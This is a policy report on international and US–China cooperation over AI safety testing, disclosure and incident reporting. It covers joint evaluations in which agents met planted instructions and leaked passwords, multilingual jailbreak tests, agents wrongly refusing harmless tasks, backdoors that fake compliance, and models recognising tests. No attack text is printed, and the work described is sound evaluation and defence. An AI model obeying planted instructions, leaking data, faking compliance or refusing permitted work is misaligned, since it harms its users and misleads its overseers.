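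Sharing a safety method may not reduce risk if the rival uses it to attempt something more dangerous, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. For example, a government might accept a 5% risk of disaster but not a 20% risk. It would then use a modest AI system with a 1% risk instead of a more powerful one with a 20% risk. If a shared safety method cut the powerful system's risk to 5%, the government would switch to that system, and the overall risk would rise from 1% to 5%. If the method cut the powerful system's risk to 0.5%, the switch would make everyone safer.

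The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from the British research group GovAI, lets users explore how a safety breakthrough could lead developers to take extra risks. It starts from a breakthrough that every relevant company and government knows about. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. How a rival will use a safety method is therefore worth considering, but it is a poor reason to keep the method secret, since the developer's own country could take the same extra risks.

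Sharing can also change who is able to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing a safety method that also helps the laggard catch up could therefore bring a second reckless competitor into the race.

### Which research is safer to share?

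Some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give it as an example of why rivals hesitate to work together, and identify four risks of doing so. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the country sharing. It might also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure, or let the rival do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

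They then consider four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's security systems; a partner plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit their own companies | Less challenging |
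| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Partners misuse the computing power or tamper with the system | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of cyberattack abilities | Partners learn how to draw out a model's full abilities, or learn military secrets | More challenging |

Verification scores well because it can be limited to confirming a claim both sides already know, whereas an evaluation is meant to discover something new. The Open Skies Treaty was limited in this way, allowing countries to fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols score well because they mostly record common knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the devices' simplicity, which let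 American officials explain them without revealing how the weapons worked.

The comparison covers risks and feasibility but does not try to measure benefits, so it is a limited guide to what to share first. Rivals can safely discuss a protocol that contains only what both already know, but they may not learn much from it. Verification would be more valuable, particularly for the kind of mutual restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, but many verification methods are still at an early stage.

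The risks also vary widely within the broad areas. Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas, but see little risk in jointly developing benchmarks. They are more worried about elicitation techniques, which get a model to perform at its best. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A rival that learned a new such technique while testing for danger could use it to improve its own models.

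### Where Carnegie and Brookings draw the line

When President Trump and President Xi met in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI. Proposals for those talks differ on what the two countries should share. Singer wants them to discuss how to test models for extreme risks and how to organise red-teaming, but not how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. He would also withhold the specialist knowledge that testers feed into models in fields such as biology, where the same facts can help a doctor or a terrorist. AI companies would advise the American side, partly to stop officials from accidentally revealing trade secrets.

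MacCarthy and Schonander would cover more topics, including testing protocols, safeguards, and ways to keep a model inside a secure environment and make open-weight models safer. Most of their limits concern politics. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would be off the agenda, and the United States would not press China to stop releasing open weights. They say each side should "feel free to share the approaches and tools" it has developed for a short list of risks, including biological weapons.

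That offer is too broad without Singer's limits, because a good biological test is partly a guide for terrorists. Singer's rule also better fits the distinction between a benchmark and an elicitation technique. But he says less about safeguards, and a country with weak ones might need better safeguards more urgently than another test.

Both proposals reject trading advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander reject bargaining of any kind. Each country would share its practices and adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. This makes talks easier to start, because neither side has to prove it kept a promise. But it rules out the deal in *The IAEA Solution*, where a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It also could not sustain the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's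 model, where each firm holds back because the other does. An exchange without conditions might produce better tests, but it would give neither country much reason to slow down.

### A benchmark, a list of prompts and a warning

A benchmark's design is the easiest of these three things to share. A country could describe the tasks, the scoring rules, the time limit and the tools the model may use, while keeping the questions secret. Testers in Britain and Shanghai already use the same published software.

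Sharing a good measure of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a target to aim for. Rivals that withhold their elicitation techniques from each other may also get different scores from the same test design. A single recommended prompt affected GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's tests, and a more sophisticated technique could have a larger effect. The countries could agree on a common set of ordinary techniques for comparisons and keep their best ones for their own tests.

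A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous to share because anyone who obtains it can use it immediately, without understanding why it works. The developer of the affected model needs the full list to fix the weakness, but a rival government could usually learn most of what it needs from a description of the type of attack, the proportion of attempts that worked and the kind of defence that helped.

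The strongest argument for giving a rival the prompts themselves is that some may also work on its models. A tester could check this on Chinese open-weight models and send each developer only the prompts that worked on its own model. Even then, the tester should first confirm that the same prompts no longer work on American models. A fix has limited value for open-weight models anyway, because the developer cannot recall the weights.

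An incident warning is the most urgent of the three. If AI agents have broken into a widely used platform, other developers need to know which behaviour to look for, which systems are at risk and how to stop the attack, but they don't need a working copy of it. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who should receive which details, and countries could agree on both before an incident happens. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the two governments might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent comes up.

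However, a safety warning can also reveal a laboratory's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), by Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing, models a laboratory that can warn the public about a proven danger while a competitor watches. The competitor learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, but also that the laboratory is probably advanced enough to have found it, which makes catching up more attractive. Companies can react quickly to news of others' progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

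In Ding's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. If the laboratory can also choose to warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to 8%, and warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. Ding's more general result is that public warnings still reduce the overall risk if the laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, because it would not otherwise accept a stronger competitor. This does not always hold if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy from warning. Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of a similar motive when he called its Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing".

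A confidential channel between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily have this advantage, because in the model the competitor never sees the confidential report. An American warning to a Chinese cybersecurity agency might reach DeepSeek or Alibaba within days, and a Chinese warning might reach OpenAI as quickly. The sender could reduce the problem by describing the flaw and the fix without naming the AI model that found it, since a hospital, for example, can install a software update without knowing which company's AI found the flaw.

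## Have different disclosure habits prevented shared testing standards?

Governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on who should see the results. Ten members have worked together on testing since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). They are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The members' disclosure rules have little in common. South Korean law requires safety reports to go to a ministry, California law requires companies to publish them, and Singapore only recommends a label.

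The members have still run three joint testing exercises and published common guidance. But most of what they have agreed on concerns methods, and they have largely avoided the questions on which their habits differ most, such as whether to tell the public which model did badly.

### Two models in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to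 get around a model's safeguards. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, and their staff judged whether the models' answers were acceptable.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all came within about 10 to 15% of it. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, English scored lower than several other languages.

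The testers had a third AI model grade the same answers to see whether software could replace human judges. It disagreed with the human judges in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model being tested gave practical advice with some warnings. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, but the human judge rejected it because the advice seemed to encourage the test. In Japanese, the disagreement rate was larger than the safety gap the testers were trying to measure. A laboratory that relied on the AI judge alone could have reported a gap that did not exist or missed a real one.

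Human judges also had trouble applying one standard everywhere. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. A helpful answer to that prompt might count as a failure in one country and be harmless in another.

The exercise also covered cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, members ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks in which a model acted as an agent.

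Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language test but call them "Model A" and "Model B" in the results, so readers cannot tell which was safer. Hiding which is which does little for security, because anyone can download both models and Singapore's institute put the prompts online. A sceptical customer could repeat the test to find out, but most won't.

### Agents that leak passwords

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In its main part, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly malicious, some were harmless but contained planted instructions, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. For example, an agent might be asked to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

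| | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Number of languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average share of acceptable answers or passes | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Highest rate of disagreement between human and AI judges | 19% | 41% |

The agents did much worse than the chatbots in the earlier exercise, although the models and tasks differed. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cautions against reading much into exact figures. The testers ran each task only once for each model and language. At a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, chance alone gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

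An agent could also fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not use the tools. An agent could therefore raise its safety score just by becoming more competent.

The testers disagreed about what counts as harm. They debated whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Annotators reading the same record of an agent's actions sometimes disagreed about whether it showed harm. France's institute proposed different instructions for the AI judge, partly so that testers could also measure how well an agent carried out a harmful task after agreeing to it. More disclosure by companies would not settle these disagreements about measurement.

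In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. The choice of puzzles mattered most. The number of attempts also affects the reported result. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A company that counted any success in ten attempts would report a much more capable model than a company that tried once, even if both honestly tested the same model.

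The United States did not take part in this exercise, but the testers used its institute's published version of the harder puzzles.

### Who runs the tests?

Members do not have equal roles in this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore's institute ran them. Money does not fully explain the difference, because Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, also has no documented role in running models.

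This division of labour may have affected the quality of the tests. In the agent exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the International Network, and Kenya's had to use scoring tools that others had designed, so the people best placed to notice a mistake in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues accept that they cannot show the division of labour caused the errors.

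Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, but smaller groups have continued to test together. Singapore and South Korea noticed in the agent test that models struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Their very different disclosure laws did not prevent them from running a follow-up on 12 routine office tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the project partly as a way for the two institutes to share expertise.

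### What the members agree to write down

In February 2026 the International Network published principles its members had agreed on. One was that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, with enough detail about methods for others to replicate the results. But the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information to share and what to withhold among the questions that remained open. The members also could not agree on how flexible a common template for test reports should be.

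Longer guidance followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is written for independent testers and covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It asks testers to document, among other things:

- the purpose of the test and exactly what it measures
- each change they made to the prompts or settings, including the versions they discarded
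- the version of the model, the company that hosted it and the software they used
- whether the model's safeguards were switched on
- the uncertainty in the results
- any sign that the model recognised the test

It also tells testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results only from another. As a starting point, they might use 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. Without this split, a tester could keep rewording a prompt until it suited those questions, and the score would overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

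A system card that met these standards would be much easier to compare with another company's. The guidance draws on a draft from America's NIST and the European Union's code of practice, which requires tests to be reproducible. American and European officials could evidently agree on what a good test record contains, even though such records go to different readers under their laws.

The agreement has two large gaps. Under the guidance, testers should keep full logs but do not have to publish them, so a test could follow the guidance closely and remain confidential. The guidance also does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. Many of the most worrying findings of 2026, such as Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, came from tests of these kinds. The members plan further guidance, with particular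 attention to agents.

An essay by Canada's institute addresses the open question about sharing by arguing for as much transparency as possible, but with "selective disclosure", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would state their aims and methods openly and withhold dangerous material, such as question sets on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI and the UK institute already do something close to this. A Chinese developer that publishes no test results would have to change more, but the approach doesn't depend on a Western legal system.

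### "Safety" disappears from the name

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of the group's focus on the science of measurement. Britain became coordinator, with the job of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

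The change also made the group easier to reconcile with American policy. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, and officials can support "measurement" whether they worry more about catastrophe or about falling behind China. The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved, but it also made it easier for members to put off deciding which risks are unacceptable.

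American officials have been open about what they want from the International Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Its participation is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

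Governments routinely pursue their interests in standards bodies, and the technical guidance shows no obvious American bias. For example, a rule about keeping tuning questions separate from test questions is just as useful to Chinese testers. But the statement gives China a reason to distrust the group, and the United States would find it awkward to admit a Chinese institute to a forum it uses to counter authoritarian influence.

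### Two sets of promises

On paper, American and Chinese companies have come closer to a common position than their governments have. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier developer among them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments announced by CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry.

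Singer (2025) compared the Chinese document with the Seoul text in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models' capabilities and limitations | Companies promise transparency | Companies promise transparency, in similar language |
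| Who should learn about risks | Governments and the public | Governments and the public |
| Finding severe threats | Red-teaming | Red-teaming |
| Limits on severe risks | Companies set thresholds and plan what to do if a model reaches them | No comparable focus on thresholds |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive |
| Open-source projects | No specific promise | Companies promise appropriate safety measures |

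The Seoul text is more specific about what companies should publish. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess their models. A company can therefore keep a good deal out of public view without breaking the Seoul commitments.

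Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing thresholds in the Chinese text. Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and companies might have seen fixed limits as too restrictive so soon after the government's crackdown on the technology industry.

### Have the companies kept their word?

Compliance with the Seoul promise to publish a framework is fairly easy to check. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index had signed. The five American signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a framework by June 2026, but France's Mistral and China's Z.ai had not, more than a year after the deadline.

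Besides promising to publish frameworks, the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four of the five American companies have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They have therefore done better on openness than on restraint, although outsiders know about the weakened and dropped pledges only because the companies had published them.

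The Chinese commitments are harder to check. They require nothing as concrete as a published framework with thresholds, so DeepSeek and Z.ai have not clearly broken them by lacking one. The promise of transparency about models' capabilities and limitations is also vague, and a company might argue that a short technical report satisfies it. But Chinese developers' habit of releasing models without safety test results fits poorly with a promise to tell the public about risks. Companies may have told the ministry more, in which case they could claim to have partly kept the promise.

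Chinese officials could still make the commitments binding. The industry ministry guides the industry alliance behind them, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and self-discipline pledge became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. American companies' voluntary promises can also become law, as California's requirement to publish safety frameworks shows. If both sets of promises become binding, however, the American ones could be enforced through publication and the Chinese ones through reports to officials.

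Government and company documents show a similar pattern. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 40 of them from the two countries in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. This is good evidence that the two sides can discuss the same problems, but weaker evidence that they want the same solution, because a call for transparency can mean informing a regulator, users or the general public.

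### China's institute outside the group

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, could in principle represent China in the International Network. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

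Several things would complicate the association's membership of the International Network. The network consists of government bodies, but the association's exact relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. As of mid-2025 the association did not test models itself, although several of its members did. One of those members, the Beijing academy, is on the American Entity List. The network was already three months old when the association launched, and the network's American founder now wants to use it against "authoritarian influence".

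These obstacles have little to do with how much Chinese companies publish. The Shanghai laboratory has published its own tests of severe risks, using British software, but China is still not in the group. South Korea is a member even though its law does not require developers to publish anything about severe risks. Several current members would struggle to meet a public disclosure requirement if membership depended on one.

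The association's existence is nonetheless encouraging for cooperation. China usually prefers to discuss global rules at the United Nations, and Singer and colleagues see the new body as a sign that China will also discuss frontier risks elsewhere. They think the government may support the association more to gain international influence than out of fear of catastrophe. Even so, a government that wants influence in these discussions has some reason to contribute useful evidence.

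### Politics, meaning and trade secrets

Political exclusion seems to be a bigger obstacle than disclosure habits to a standard that includes China. It also affects allies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers, even though Britain and the United States already had compatible methods and a long record of joint work.

Different meanings of "safety" do hinder shared testing, but only partly. Besides political speech, China's filing standard covers privacy and intellectual property, two of the five subjects in the International Network's language test. Testers from both sides could probably leave out the political questions and agree on many about stolen passwords or pirated programs. They would still have to settle local details, as Canada's trouble with *The Waste Land* shows.

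Commercial secrecy affects every country. The agent test included a closed model without naming it, and the guidance on automated tests cannot require a developer to provide a version without safeguards. A shared testing method is of limited use if each company decides who may use it on its best model.

Disclosure habits matter most once a test is over. The members have shown that they can agree on how to produce a result, but they have not yet tried very hard to agree on who should see it. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the agent exercise was aimed at improving methods, "not ranking models". This probably made it easier for governments to take part, because none had to embarrass a company at home or abroad. But it also means that a hospital in Nairobi can learn almost nothing from the joint tests about which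 model to buy.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take up that question in a larger forum. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
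- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

The G20 includes China and India as well as the United States and the European Union, so the compact could reach countries that are not in the International Network. AISI is to publish proposals for new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

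The second aim goes further than the International Network's guidance because it covers developers as well as testers and names the public as an audience. It also allows very different systems, since an American company could point to its system cards and a Chinese one to its reports to the authorities, and both could claim to be open about risks. To change anything, the compact would have to specify which findings the public must see, what counts as an incident and how quickly a developer must report one. Existing national and state deadlines range from hours to weeks.

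Governments may find it easier to start with incident reporting. They could agree on a short list of incidents to report, such as an AI agent breaking into a real organisation's systems, without first settling how much of a safety test to publish. Compliance with a shared reporting deadline would also be simple to check against the date of any attack that became public.

Britain is not in a strong bargaining position because its government has rejected compulsory testing of frontier models, so it would be asking other countries to accept openness that it does not require by law. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. By the time of his announcement, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to OpenAI's, but the announcement mentions no conversation with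 a Chinese developer.

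## What have the United States and China agreed to tell each other?

China is outside the International Network, but it has been discussing AI with the United States directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a channel for telling each other about incidents. American officials have since described further understandings about pre-release testing and military AI, but Chinese accounts do not clearly confirm them.

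### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two countries then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue, a gap Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

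The two sides may have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes what appear to be these 2024 talks. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated earlier talks on climate. Just meeting achieves much of that aim, but managing risks takes follow-up work. This difference could help explain why nothing came of the talks, but the change of American president eight months later is at least as plausible a reason.

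Presidents Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments presented the result differently. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), led with benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a daily briefing that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* describes the May agreement as one to "start talking" about best practices and guardrails.

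Neither government seemed in a hurry. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had not commented publicly on the talks since confirming them. Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access to its best ones. A White House memo had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

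According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials argued that the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

### The two September texts

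The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders were due to meet in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese state news report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), covers the trade talks first and gives AI one short sentence at the end.

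Trump then played down expectations. On 24 September, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. The White House nonetheless announced an agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both versions.

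| Subject | White House wording | Chinese government wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
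| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout, so the governments apparently disagree even about the term.

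The difference is probably just branding, but specialists normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and no government has reported an accident with such a system. An official wanting to avoid an awkward disclosure could argue that a break-in by today's AI agents was not an "SI incident". A one-line definition of that term would remove the problem.

The dates also differ slightly, because "by November" allows a meeting earlier than "in November" does. Both texts call the meeting the "next" exchange, so the governments presumably counted the New York talks as the first.

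Both passages require little. Each side will "exchange views", which it could do without revealing any test results. Neither passage mentions developers, unreleased models or a deadline for warning the other side. The commitment to set up a channel is firmer, but it also doesn't specify what the two sides would share.

Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the news agency that such working-level mechanisms suggested an effort to make the calmer relationship last.

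### What each side wanted from November

The fullest public account of China's aims for the next round is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media outlet linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the outlet that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The post sets out three areas for progress:

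- a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for a side that fails to report
- a broader discussion of AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard

Bessent described the American expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

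Eleven days earlier, his government had refused to publish any part of its framework for testing models before release. Chinese negotiators might therefore learn things about American testing that the American public has not been told. How much they would learn depends on what "best practices" means, which could be anything from a general description of who tests what to the design of a particular test.

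The two governments also test for different things. The tests China requires before launch mostly concern content security, while the classified American tests measure cyber abilities. An exchange between the officials who run those two programmes might therefore not be very useful. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably be better partners for American testers than China's internet regulator.

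### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In October, officials had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The timing was not ideal, because Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days earlier. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders talked for an hour in total, covering all subjects.

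Trump and Xi took different positions in public. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump's opposition is a setback for Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

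The two positions are compatible, because Trump objected to global rules and Xi was asking for bilateral coordination. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His support for guardrails was a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was.

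Bessent then announced a more specific agreement, which he describes in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

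Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, contains neither version, only Xi's general call for human control. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any minimum guardrails. China may have agreed to more than it published, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other government has described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

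It is also unclear whether the round planned for November took place. Bessent had said in advance that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have regarded the leaders' conversation as part of it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither an agreed list of incidents nor an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

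### What would a working incident channel need?

An incident channel works only if someone knows when to use it, someone answers, and the message contains enough information for the other side to act. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements. Together with Berkowitz's earlier report, it shows how much of this was missing.

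| What the channel needs | What the public knew by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A threshold for sending a warning | The incident should be "serious", with no definition |
| A contact point with staff on duty | Not which office would staff it |
| Agreed content for the message | Not what kinds of notification each side would give |
| A deadline | Warnings should be prompt, with no number of hours |
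| A duty to reply or act | Not what happens after an alert |

Officials may have settled some of this in private. A government has good reason to keep the contact details secret, since false alarms from pranksters or hackers would be dangerous. But developers need to know the threshold to tell their government promptly when an incident has crossed it.

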